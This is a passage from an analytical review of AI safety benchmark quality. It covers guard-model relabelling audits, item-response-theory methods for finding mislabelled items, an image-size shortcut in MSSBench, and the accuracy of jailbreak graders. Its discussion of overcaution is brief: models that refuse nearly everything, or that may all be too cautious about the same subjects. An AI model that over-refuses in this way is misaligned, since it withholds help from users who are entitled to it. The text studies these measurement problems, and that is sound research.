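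The students confirmed the original label on 72.5% of the prompts, changed it from safe to harmful on 15.2%, and changed it from harmful to safe on 12.3%. These are shares of all the prompts, since they add up to 100%, although the paper's wording could suggest that students overturned 15.2% of the safe labels. A breakdown by type of prompt supports this reading. Students changed the label from safe to harmful on 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose, and on 7.0% of the others. Since 70.1% of the prompts were adversarial, the weighted average is 15.2%, which matches the overall figure.

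The 27.5% comes from prompts that classifiers trained on WildGuardMix's labels could not decide, where wrong labels and borderline cases were both likely to be common, so it should not be read as the error rate of the whole dataset. The team did not relabel WildGuardTest, the set researchers use to score guards. For 1,050 of the 1,275 prompts, the new label is one student's opinion.

The team, from the universities of Groningen and Bucharest, Adobe and NVIDIA, trained guards on the new data, so they had an interest in showing that human labels were better than the originals. But they did not select prompts on which their own guard had lost points, and the students could not favour any guard because they saw only the prompt. In one experiment that supports the new labels, a guard trained on the original labels had an average F1 of 0.800 on held-out benchmarks, and the same guard trained on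 the students' labels for the same prompts had 0.811. The gain is small next to the 95% intervals of roughly ±0.012 that Ferrao and colleagues give for two of their other guards.

### Relabelling where a guard objected

CourtGuard, a system built by Suleymanov and colleagues at Virginia Tech and ADA University, judges answers through a debate. One language model argues that an answer is dangerous, another defends it, and a third decides. All three receive excerpts from OpenAI's usage policies and from the safety standard of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. CourtGuard often disagreed with the labels in the test sets, so its developers reviewed the disagreements. They changed a label only if three people all agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning.

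Requiring unanimity is strict, but the reviewers were not blind. They saw CourtGuard's objection to a label, along with the arguments for it, and decided only whether to accept it. Unanimity protects against accepting weak objections but does not correct wrong labels that CourtGuard did not flag.

The team changed 14.67% of the labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat. These percentages match 22 of the 150 BeaverTails answers and 39 of the 270 ToxicChat items in the sample, so they are almost certainly shares of all sampled items, not only of the disputed ones. They are weak evidence about the full datasets because the team drew small stratified samples.

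Suleymanov and colleagues say they focused on content that CourtGuard had flagged but that was labelled safe in the benchmark. Their results show that many labels also changed from unsafe to safe. The number of items labelled unsafe fell from 817 to 799. The version of CourtGuard that gained most gave 96 more correct verdicts after the audit, so at least 96 labels must have changed. Given the net fall of 18 in unsafe labels, at least 39 labels changed from safe to unsafe and at least 57 from unsafe to safe.

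Unlike Ferrao and colleagues, they also rescored the guards on the new labels. The table shows some of the results for all 1,785 items. GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3-70B are the language models a system runs on, and multi-agent voting combines the verdicts of three judges.

| System | Correct before | Correct after | Gain | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard, GPT-OSS-20B, two rounds of debate | 1,527 | 1,619 | 92 | 0.845 | 0.899 |
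| CourtGuard, GPT-OSS-20B, one round | 1,523 | 1,619 | 96 | 0.839 | 0.897 |
| Multi-agent voting, GPT-OSS-20B | 1,505 | 1,591 | 86 | 0.837 | 0.886 |
| WildGuard | 1,499 | 1,569 | 70 | 0.834 | 0.874 |
| Multi-agent voting, Llama-3-70B | 1,529 | 1,593 | 64 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| CourtGuard, Llama-3-70B, two rounds | 1,526 | 1,586 | 60 | 0.827 | 0.866 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 1,348 | 1,400 | 52 | 0.727 | 0.757 |

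The ranking by F1 barely changed after the audit. Excluding two rows that repeat other systems' figures, four of the 210 pairs among the 21 systems swapped places (Kendall's tau = 0.96). CourtGuard ranked first both before and after.

The audit did, however, determine which system had the most correct verdicts. Before the audit, CourtGuard was two items behind multi-agent voting on Llama-3-70B, effectively a tie, and afterwards it was 26 ahead. On BeaverTails, WildGuard led CourtGuard by 80% to 75% before the audit, and both scored 89% after it.

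Some of this gain is probably legitimate. Every system in the comparison agreed with the labels on more items after the audit, including guards that other teams had trained on other data. The better guards also tended to gain more than the weak ones, as we would expect if the new labels are more accurate. xGuard, which was right on only 57% of the items, gained eight correct verdicts.

But CourtGuard's advantage did not extend to the version that runs on Llama-3-70B. It uses the same debate and the same policies, yet it gained only 60 items, fewer than WildGuard, and dropped from third place to sixth by correct verdicts. If CourtGuard had pulled ahead because its method applies the policies better, both versions should have benefited. The likelier explanation is that the reviewers worked from the objections of the GPT-OSS-20B version, and so corrected the labels that had cost that version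 points. (The paper does not state which version they used.)

The same team also built a test set in which three annotators labelled every answer, not just the disputed ones. On this set, CourtGuard on GPT-OSS-20B was right on 91.4% to 91.8% of the answers, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, OpenAI's guard, was right on 91.9%. On the audited benchmarks, CourtGuard leads GPT-OSS-Safeguard by 90.7% to 85.3%, so its lead depends on the test. The contrast does not measure how much the audit contributed, because the items differ and CourtGuard was already ahead on those benchmarks before the audit.

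The shifts are large compared with the differences that papers about guards base their claims on. On ToxicChat, the audit raised CourtGuard's F1 by 0.20, WildGuard's by 0.13 and LlamaGuard 4's by 0.08, while xGuard's fell by 0.02. Ferrao and colleagues claim the best average over five benchmarks, including ToxicChat, with a lead of 0.021 over the strongest competitor. Lenin and colleagues report a lead of 2.6 points out of 100 on six benchmarks, including BeaverTails, over the strongest rival that checks answers as they are written. Either lead could be real, but the existing labels are too uncertain to show whether it is.

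### Why checking only the failures favours the guard

When developers recheck the labels only on examples their guard got wrong, the corrections can raise its score but never lower it, as in the relabelling by Nahum and colleagues. This also distorts comparisons with other guards.

Suppose two guard models, A and B, each give the true answer on 90% of 1,000 prompts, and their mistakes are independent of each other and of the labels. The labels are wrong on 100 of these prompts.

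- On the 900 prompts with correct labels, each guard scores 810.
- On the 100 with wrong labels, each guard gives the true answer on 90 and loses the point. On the other 10 it makes the same mistake as the label and gains a point.
- Both guards therefore score 820, although both deserve 900.

Now A's developers examine its 180 failures and correct the 90 wrong labels among them. A's score rises to 910, which is 10 more than it would be if every label were correct, because nobody has checked the 10 prompts where A's wrong answer matched a wrong label. B gives the correct answer on 81 of the 90 relabeled prompts and the wrong one on 9, so it gains 81 points and loses 9, for a score of 892.

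Guards A and B are equally good but now appear to be 18 items apart, even though every correction was right. The difference comes entirely from 18 mislabeled prompts on which they disagree. A is right on nine and B on the other nine, but the audit corrected only the nine on which A is right.

In practice, guards often make the same mistakes, which reduces the distortion. The distortion grows if the reviewers tend to accept the guard's label in doubtful cases, as its developers might.

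*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is the company Astroware AI's report on its own prompt guard. The guard's smaller version has an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven benchmarks. It misses 9.5% of the prompts labelled harmful and flags 4.3% of those labelled harmless. Astroware reviewed the remaining failures and concluded that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks.

That may well be true, and it would mean that the guard misses fewer harmful prompts than its score suggests. It misses 95 of every 1,000 prompts labelled harmful. If just over half of those 95 are really harmless, the true miss rate is about 5%. But the guard also flagged the other 905, and its score counts all of them as correct. If only 5% of those labels were wrong too, about 45 of the flagged prompts would be false alarms. Reviewing only the failures cannot reveal these errors, so it cannot produce a corrected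 F1 score or show that HaloGuard is better than a competitor whose failures nobody reviewed.

### An audit that favours no guard

The remedy is to choose the items without regard to any guard's performance. An auditor draws a random sample of the benchmark and gives it to annotators, who apply the benchmark's own written definition without seeing the original labels or the guards' classifications. The auditor then scores every guard on the new labels. Of the audits described here, the one by Ferrao and colleagues comes closest to this procedure because its annotators were blind, but its sample was not random.

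A random sample can take a lot of checking if most labels are right. Developers who have already reviewed their guard's failures can add a sample of its successes. In the example, if A's developers also checked 200 of its 820 successes, they would expect to find two or three wrong labels. Scaled up to all 820, that gives an estimate of about 10 undeserved points, with a standard error of about 6. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that a final lead of 18 needs explaining. The developers would have to do the same for B before comparing the two guards.

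To determine which of two guards gives more correct verdicts, annotators only need to relabel the items on which the guards disagree, because correcting any other label changes both guards' accuracy equally. A and B disagree on 180 of the 1,000 prompts, so blind annotators could label just those 180 and find all 18 wrong labels that affect the comparison. This method does not work for F1, which also depends on the items on which the guards agree.

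### Mistakes, different policies and disagreement

Suleymanov and colleagues judged all eight sets by the policies of MLCommons and OpenAI, not by each set's own definition of harm, so a label they changed was not necessarily an annotation error. They describe the audit as removing label noise when they present the scores, but they write in their discussion of the individual datasets that the changes often reflect different policies or borderline cases and do not imply that the original benchmark was wrong.

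HarmBench illustrates the second description. ShieldGemma 9B labelled nearly all the HarmBench answers safe, and its accuracy fell from 43% to 36% in the audit. For such a guard, a loss of about 15 items out of 210 means that labels moved from safe to unsafe. This shift is expected from the change of rules, because HarmBench requires an unambiguous instance of the harmful behaviour, while the new policies also forbid answers that merely make harm easier. Some of the changes were still corrections by HarmBench's own standard, such as harmful answers in other languages that an automated judge had missed.

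On BeaverTails, the labels changed in the other direction. The same guard's figure rose from 18% to 33%, so practically all 22 changes must have been from unsafe to safe. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because so few of the sampled answers were labelled safe that hardly any could have changed from safe to unsafe.

JailJudge's definition is closest to the policies used in the audit, and its scores changed little. Both examples that the team chose to illustrate wrong labels also come from JailJudge. In one, a model recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes, and the original label is "safe", which most readers would consider a mistake. In the other, a model agrees to write a fake news article, but the quoted part contains no article. Whether that is unsafe depends on whether the policy forbids agreeing to write the article or only writing it.

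Small details of a policy can decide a label. The team summarized the MLCommons rules as instructions for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, under which medical advice is a violation if it lacks a clear disclaimer. A sentence telling the user to see a doctor could therefore change an answer's label from unsafe to safe. Under the instructions for CourtGuard's judge, however, disclaimers do not make harmful content safe.

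Ferrao and colleagues gave their students WildGuard's own categories of harm, so a difference in policy explains less of their result than disagreement between people does. With the labels reduced to two, students who labelled the same prompt had an agreement of 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If students called about half of the prompts harmful, two of them disagreed on roughly 22% of prompts, and on fewer if the split was less even.

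The students disagreed with 27.5% of the original labels. So even if another equally careful student had assigned the original labels, the re-annotation would have changed about four fifths as many labels as it did. Most of the roughly 351 changed labels therefore cannot confidently be counted as errors. The prompts make this plausible. One asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back, which a student rated completely harmful. Another asks for a comedy sketch about refugees and was rated "uncertain harmful".

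A detailed written policy reduces such disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. Suleymanov and colleagues had three annotators label every answer in a test set using the MLCommons policy. The annotators agreed unanimously on 87.7% of answers on average, but on only 64% of answers to Puzzler, an attack that only hints at its goal. A majority vote gives the other 36% labels that look as certain as the rest, and a guard model that agrees with the outvoted annotator is marked wrong.

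## Finding faulty labels from models' answers and from image files

Relabelling a random sample doesn't bias an audit towards any model, but annotators spend most of their time confirming correct labels. Audits that start from existing data take less work. Leaderboards hold dozens of models' answers to the same questions, and a question that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones may be mislabelled. A benchmark's image files can also reveal a problem if a trivial property, such as a photograph's size, predicts its label.

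### Questions that strong models get wrong

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies three statistics from educational testing to results from HELM, a public leaderboard. The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, where 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one.

The method rests on an assumption that developers usually make without stating it when they report one average score: the number of correct answers captures everything the benchmark can measure about a model's ability. If so, and if a model's answers to different questions are independent once its ability is known, every question must follow the Rasch model:

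probability of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty)

σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1, so on every question a model's chance of answering correctly rises with its ability. Two quantities that both rise with ability cannot be negatively correlated across models, so a sound question should correlate positively with the other questions and with the total score.

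Suppose six guard models classify ten prompts as harmful or harmless. One prompt asks how to kill a frozen Python process, and the benchmark wrongly labels it harmful. The weaker guards tend to classify it as harmful too because it contains the word "kill", and their answer is scored as correct.

| Guard | Total out of 10 | Python prompt | A sound prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 1 |
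| C | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The item-total correlation is the ordinary correlation between a question's column and the totals. For the Python prompt it is −0.62. Correcting the label gives A, B and D a point each, takes a point each from C, E and F, and raises the correlation to 0.81.

The tetrachoric correlation compares two questions at a time. It assumes that a model answers a question correctly when a hidden, normally distributed score exceeds a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two questions' hidden scores that would produce the observed counts of right and wrong answers. In the example, one guard got both prompts right, one got both wrong, and four got only one right, which gives a correlation of −0.5. For each question, Truong and colleagues average its correlations with all the other questions in the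 benchmark.

A question's scalability coefficient is the sum of its covariances with all the other questions, divided by the spread expected from chance alone. A negative value again marks the question as suspect.

Truong and colleagues show that a correct label can also produce a negative correlation when a benchmark measures more than one ability and its questions depend on those abilities in opposite directions. This can happen in safety benchmarks. If a benchmark contains mostly harmful prompts that a model should refuse and a few harmless ones that it should answer, a model that refuses nearly everything gets a high total score but fails the harmless prompts. Those prompts then look faulty even though their labels are correct.

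### What the experts confirmed

Truong and colleagues ranked the questions of nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation and had experts review the fifty most suspicious in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the fifty had real flaws.

The experts counted ambiguous questions and faults in the grading program among these flaws, as well as annotation errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader rejected "$7.00" as an answer to a question about dollars because it did not match the expected "$7". The answer key was correct, so the error was in the response label.

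To save the experts' time, the proposed procedure first sends each flagged question to a language model, together with the official answer and several models' responses. The language model classifies the question as valid or invalid and gives a reason, which an expert checks. Truong and colleagues tested this step with OpenAI's o1 on the first 100 questions of GSM8K rather than on flagged questions. People judged about 30 of the 100 invalid, and 93.3% of those were grading faults. The paper reports o1's precision as 98%, but with only about 30 invalid questions, wrongly marking one valid question as invalid would lower precision to 97%. The 98% is more likely the share of all 100 judgments that were correct.

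Correcting GSM8K can change how models rank. According to Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original questions and second from the top on the version that Vendrow and colleagues corrected. The leading models score close to the maximum on this benchmark, so a few questions can change a model's rank substantially.

AIR-Bench is the only safety benchmark among the nine. Its 5,693 prompts cover harms named in government regulations and company policies. One of its makers reviewed the flagged prompts. Many of the faults came from rewriting prompts in slang or dialect. One prompt, meant to test whether a model produces ethnic stereotypes, asks for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". Models that wrote about actual birds scored better than models that treated the word as slang for a woman. Another prompt asks how a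 family restaurant in Mumbai could start keeping its accounts on a computer. Its category in AIR-Bench is negative stereotyping, and the grader passed any answer that recommended consulting a professional.

In both cases a model's score depends on something other than safety. Truong and colleagues do not rescore the models without such prompts, so their audit does not show whether AIR-Bench's ranking would change. A precision figure also cannot serve as an error rate, because the fifty reviewed prompts are less than 1% of AIR-Bench and the method chose them because they looked worst. On AIR-Bench, the method had answers from only 41 models, fewer than the 60 to 80 that Truong and colleagues recommend, and answers from many similar models add little information.

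### A curve that should rise and falls instead

The Rasch model gives every question a curve of the same shape. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, by Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the AI company Writer, fits a more flexible curve to each item:

probability of matching the label = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (θ − b))

The model's ability is θ and the item's difficulty is b. The parameter a sets how sharply the probability of matching the label changes with ability. A very weak model matches the label with probability c, for example by guessing, and an arbitrarily strong one with probability d. On a sound item, d should be close to 1, but it should be low if the label is wrong, because strong models then give a different answer.

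Estimating d directly turned out to be unreliable. Most estimates sat at almost exactly 1, which left no way to rank those items, and the fitting program sometimes settled on a poor solution. For one mislabelled item it returned 0.73. Land and Bikel therefore fitted every item twice, once with d fixed at 1, so that the curve can only rise with ability, and once with d fixed at 0, so that it can only fall. Their indicator is the difference in fit:

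indicator = average log-likelihood with d = 0 − average log-likelihood with d = 1

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a curve gives to the observed answers, so values nearer to zero mean a better fit. For the Python prompt, the best-fitting curve that never falls is flat at 0.5, which gives −0.69 per guard. A curve that falls from 0.75 for the weaker guards to almost 0 for A and B gives about −0.38. The indicator is the difference, about 0.3, and any positive value marks the label as suspect.

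All of this requires an estimate of each model's ability, which is calculated from the same possibly faulty labels. To reduce the effect of those faults, the audit first estimated ability from the 16,300 items with an item-total correlation above 0.2, then held those estimates fixed while fitting the individual items.

The data were the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and mathematics. The other four test reward models, which developers use to score answers when training chat models. Each item in these four is a prompt with several answers, and the model must pick the best one. Some of these items concern safety, for example whether a refusal is better than a helpful answer.

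Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, not counting items on which either answer was acceptable. The much simpler item-total correlation reached 88% on its own top 200, and the two methods tied at 98% in the top 100. A language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether items were mislabelled after reading arguments from models on both sides. Land and Bikel reviewed the top items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 detected many errors but sometimes defended a label where neither answer was clearly better. GPT-5.4 may also share mistakes with the strong models whose answers the indicator uses, in which case the 95% is too high.

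### What the answers cannot reveal

An indicator's precision can be very different from the error rate, as the audit shows. The indicator flagged 874 of the 19,164 items it could score, and GPT-5.4 classified 81% of these as mislabelled or a matter of taste. It classified 3% of the unflagged items the same way, which is about 550 items, so the indicator missed roughly four in ten of all the faulty items. By this count, about 6.6% of the items are faulty.

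If every model agrees with a wrong label, their answers make the item look like an easy one, so the error stays hidden. Land and Bikel had to exclude 1,685 items on which all the chat models gave the same answer. About half of all the items they excluded were safety items, and the exclusions removed 23% of all safety items. Most of these are probably clear cases with correct labels, but if today's models have all learned to be too cautious about the same subject, the resulting errors would be among them.

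The indicator can also flag correct labels. It was positive for six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions written and checked by experts, and the audit treated those six labels as correct. On such questions, weak models guess while strong models may all choose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a wrong label. A person therefore needs to check each flagged item. Correcting only flagged items also favours the strong models whose disagreement with the label raised the flag, for the same reason that reviewing only a guard's failures favours that guard.

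### How errors pass from one benchmark to the next

Many benchmarks reuse questions and answers from older ones because human labels are expensive. Land and Bikel found mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, in the benchmarks built from them. One section of JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, takes its labels from MMLU-Pro. The indicator was positive for 14% of the items in that section. Corrections to older benchmarks are rarely carried over to newer ones, so a repaired version such as MMLU-Redux doesn't fix the copies that other teams have already made.

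Copying can also multiply a faulty label. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, presents each pair of answers in several styles. For the prompt "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", both answers refuse to help, as if the question were about violence. Neither refusal is clearly better, but the benchmark labels one as correct, and the prompt appears in nine items.

RM-Bench's rule for making hard items caused many more problems. It pairs a short correct answer with a detailed answer into which a model has inserted mistakes. In some pairs, the short answer's brevity is a worse flaw than the mistakes, so the answer labeled wrong is the better one. The indicator was positive for 32% of the hard chat items, compared with about 5% of the safety items across the reward-model benchmarks.

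Errors that spread through public data can end up in a model's training. On the suspect items, most reward models matched the label only about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched it 78% of the time. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public collections, which may overlap with the benchmarks. They may also have tuned it for these benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* cannot distinguish between these explanations because the training data are not public.

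This could affect the model's published rank on RewardBench 2, where it is among the leaders. The indicator was positive for about 10% of the items in that benchmark. If the 40-percentage-point difference also holds there, agreement with doubtful labels adds about four points to the model's score relative to other reward models.

### When the size of a photograph predicts the label

A benchmark can have a serious fault even if every label is correct. MSSBench tests whether multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, recognise danger in a situation. Its chat part contains 600 pairs of cases. The cases in each pair have the same request but different photographs, only one of which makes the request dangerous. In one pair, a user asks for the best camera settings for moving trains, once from above a rail yard and once while standing on the track.

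*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) reports that a rule based only on image size gets 988 of the 1,200 cases in this test right, or 82.3%. The rule classifies a photograph as "unsafe" if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels and as "safe" otherwise. It works because the benchmark's makers took the safe photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, and the unsafe ones from the web, where images are often larger.

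To check whether their cut-off only suited the data they had chosen it on, Barrios and Barrios split the cases at random into two halves 200 times. Each time, they chose the best cut-off on one half and tested it on the other. The best cut-off was 640 pixels in 197 of the 200 splits, and accuracy on the other half again averaged 82.3%.

They also built a "file-only reader", a classifier that receives seven properties of the image file, such as its dimensions, size in bytes and JPEG quality. They tested it only on groups of cases that it had not trained on, and its AUROC was 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance.

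These results do not show how many labels are wrong. Even if someone checked all 1,200 cases and confirmed every label, the size rule would still score 82.3%. The only evidence about label errors is very limited. One annotator, who did not know the labels, saw danger in 4 of 20 situations that MSSBench lists as unsafe because they are offensive. Item statistics would not reveal the link between image size and label either. A model that relied on image size would get most items right and score high overall, so those items would correlate positively with the total score and look sound.

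A rule based on the size cue scores above 80% on balanced pairs without any understanding of the scenes. An accuracy of 80% is therefore weak evidence that a model understands them, even though it seems far better than chance. Of the seven commercial models that Barrios and Barrios tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule. Four did worse, and the differences for Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were within statistical error.

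The evidence suggests that the models mostly did not use the cue. Barrios and Barrios placed every photograph in a frame of 1024 by 1024 pixels, which hides its original size. The results of the two open models that had ranked the scenes best barely changed. They also examined how the five commercial models with results for each case did on the 212 cases where the size rule fails. A model that relied on size should do worse on these cases, among both the safe and the unsafe scenes, but no model showed a clear drop in either group.

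### Scores and ranks on 88 controlled pairs

To test the models without the cue, Barrios and Barrios selected the 142 pairs in which the two photographs' longer sides are within 20% of each other. They then removed the pairs in which the file-only reader still clearly favoured the right answer, which left 88. The size rule scores exactly 50% on these.

| Model | Accuracy on all 600 pairs | Rank | Accuracy on the 88 pairs | Rank |
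|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 1 | 92.0% | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 2 | 81.8% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2% | 3 | 79.5% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 4 | 83.0% | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 5 | 84.1% | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 6 | 71.0% | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 7 | 66.5% | 7 |

All seven models now clearly outperform the size rule. Their accuracies changed by less than six points, and most rose, so the models recognise much of the danger. This conclusion was plausible before, but the full benchmark could not support it.

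Five of the 21 pairs of models changed order (Kendall's tau = 0.52), all among the four models in the middle, while the first model and the last two kept their ranks. Little can be concluded from these changes, because the four models were within 3.5 points of each other on the full benchmark, and differences of up to 4.5 points are too small to interpret on only 176 cases.

Barrios and Barrios also compared fourteen open models by AUROC. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.71. Qwen3.5-0.8B rose from 13th to 5th, and Qwen3.5-9B fell from 4th to 9th. Some of the difference between the rankings is again due to the small number of pairs.

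The controlled pairs may still contain some cues. The selection guaranteed that the original file-only reader would fail on them, so Barrios and Barrios trained a new one within the 88 pairs. It reached an AUROC of 0.597, which suggests that a weak signal remains. Photographic style could also still differ between COCO and the web, since checks on file size or JPEG quality would not detect this.

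The audit found no comparable leak through image size in five other sets of situations, but the photographs were not always necessary there either. In HoliSafe, the two cases in each pair share an image and differ only in the request. One model still reached an AUROC of 0.914 with the image removed. The wording of a request can legitimately reveal danger in such a task, but a high score is then weak evidence that the model can interpret a photograph.

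### Ranking a danger and labelling it

A model that labels a dangerous scene "safe" may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected some danger but had too high a threshold for answering "unsafe". To distinguish these cases, Barrios and Barrios measured the probability that each open model assigned to "unsafe". Qwen3.5-2B gave "unsafe" a higher probability for the unsafe scene than for the safe one in 88.0% of the 600 pairs, but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%.

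Part of this gap of 48 points is unavoidable, because it is easier to put two scenes in the right order than to label both correctly. The label-swap comparison measures that part by exchanging the safe and unsafe labels at random within each pair:

1. With random labels, the model orders half of the pairs correctly, so its ranking rate is 50%.
2. Qwen3.5-2B gave the two scenes different labels in 40.4% of the pairs. With random labels, half of these are right, or 20.2% of all pairs.
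3. The gap expected with random labels is 50 − 20.2 = 29.8 points.
4. The excess is 48 − 29.8 = 18.2 points.

The excess always equals the ranking rate minus the ordinary accuracy, here 88.0 − 69.8. It was clearly above zero for 12 of the 14 open models. Even a model with the best possible threshold would show some excess, typically about 8 points for models that rank well, but 10 models had a larger excess than their AUROC predicts. On the 88 controlled pairs, 13 of the 14 still ranked better than they labelled, so image size does not explain the result.

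Random errors in MSSBench's labels do not explain the excess either, because on average they shrink it, just as they shrank the lead in the example of two classifiers. Systematic errors could enlarge it. Part of the excess arises because the models order the two scenes of a pair better than they order unrelated scenes, and this part is especially sensitive to systematic errors. Reversing the labels of 9 to 11 well-chosen pairs, under 2% of the total, is enough to make that advantage statistically uncertain.

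A better threshold would improve the labels, but not necessarily the answers users see. Barrios and Barrios gave Qwen3.5-2B and another open model, LFM2.5-VL-3B, the requests from 150 pairs without asking for a safety label. Three language models judged whether each answer mentioned any risk, and their majority verdict agreed with two human annotators on about 95% of a sample of 100. Qwen3.5-2B mentioned a risk in 55% of its answers to unsafe scenes and 45% of its answers to safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B did so in about a quarter of its answers to each. When asked about photographing trains from the track, both models recommended camera settings without mentioning the track.

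## Jailbreak success rates checked against human labels

A comparison of guard models uses the same item labels for every model, but an attack success rate depends on response labels, which a grader must assign to each new answer an attack produces. Many papers calculate the rate over harmful requests instead of answers, and count a request as a success if the grader flags at least one answer to it.

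People seldom do this grading because there are too many answers. One common method, Best-of-N, produces up to 10,000 answers per request. With 100 requests and four target models, that is as many as four million answers, which would take one person more than thirty working years at a minute each. Researchers therefore use automated graders, whose developers check them against a modest number of human labels. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that HarmBench's classifier was first tested on about 600.

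### 6,642 answers labelled by people

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, examined whether such checks hold up on the answers that attacks actually produce. Their paper was a poster at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and is a different work from *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which measured how often graders contradict themselves. The audit had five steps:

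1. The team drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench's test set.
2. They ran five methods against four open models: a small and a large Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. The simplest method sends the request unaltered, and others use a grader's verdicts to guide the attack.
3. A first grader, StrongREJECT, scored every answer for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Only answers with a score above 0.5 went to people.
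4. People rated these answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 or more as harmful. Raters judged whether the model was complying, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.
5. Four other graders labelled the same answers: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier.

Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. The team labelled 2,370 answers and hired annotators labelled 4,272. These add up to the 6,642 given in the abstract, so the 6,442 given elsewhere in the text is a mistake. More seriously, the paper reports the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642.

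The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped. According to the paper, the number of answers falls with each step up the five-point scale, so the top three levels can hold at most 60% of the answers, and the harmful share cannot be 78%. The sample is therefore far from the "relatively balanced" one the paper describes. People rejected nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts.

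To compare the other four graders, the team selected 2,746 answers, half of them harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack. Random guessing would be right half the time on this set, and the graders' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (both figures appear in the paper).

Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On answers to unaltered requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma. Answers from small models were slightly harder to grade overall. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have helped much.

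Accuracy also varied by topic and by request. It averaged 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to grade, which the team released as a separate benchmark called ReliableBench. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the team picked those requests for high accuracy on the same answers. A benchmark of easily graded requests may also leave out important harms.

Agreement among the graders did not guarantee that they were right. On answers where the other three graders all contradicted the human label, one grader's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that graders share weaknesses, but wrong human labels would produce the same pattern, since every competent grader would contradict them.

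Errors in the human labels are probably not the main cause of the low score. The team rechecked 90 of the hired annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. If 5% of all 6,642 labels were wrong at random, about a fifth of the "harmful" labels would be false, because harmless answers are so common. The balanced set contains nearly all of the "harmful" labels, but a perfect grader would still score about 90% on it, far above 57%.

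Different definitions could account for more. Level 2 on the scale counts as harmless and level 3 as harmful, although level 2 includes answers with incomplete information and level 3 includes answers with incomplete instructions. HarmBench's definition is stricter, so its classifier could reject many level 3 answers and still be correct by that definition.

### Why a good grader can score 50%

The same graders do much better in other tests. In the single-author preprint *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran HarmBench's classifier on 596 answers, each labeled by three people, that HarmBench's makers had collected to validate the classifier. It agreed with the majority label on 90.1% of them. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) includes a smaller check of Llama Guard 3, which agreed with two raters on 92 of 97 answers. In all five disagreements, it counted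 a harmless answer as a successful jailbreak.

Graders also do well on answers to jailbreaks, which a validation set might not include. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compared six graders on two human-labelled sets. One set had 400 answers to five kinds of attack, some of which Schwinn and colleagues also used. HarmBench's classifier matched the human labels on 88.3% of these answers. The best grader, JADES, matched them on 92.3%, although its developers had built the set.

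The second set contains 330 answers and no outright refusals. JADES was 95.2% accurate on it, but labeling every answer a failure would have been 78% accurate, because only 73 of the answers were successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's grader was 85.5% accurate and had a precision of only 64.7%.

Much of the gap between about 90% and about 55% comes from how Schwinn and colleagues selected answers. Their annotators saw only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. On a balanced set of such answers, half harmful and half harmless, StrongREJECT itself would score exactly 50%, however accurate it was overall, because it called all of them harmful. A grader that usually agrees with StrongREJECT would also score close to 50%. Similarly, HarmBench's classifier would fall from 90% to 50% in Gao's test if he kept only a balanced set of the answers it had flagged.

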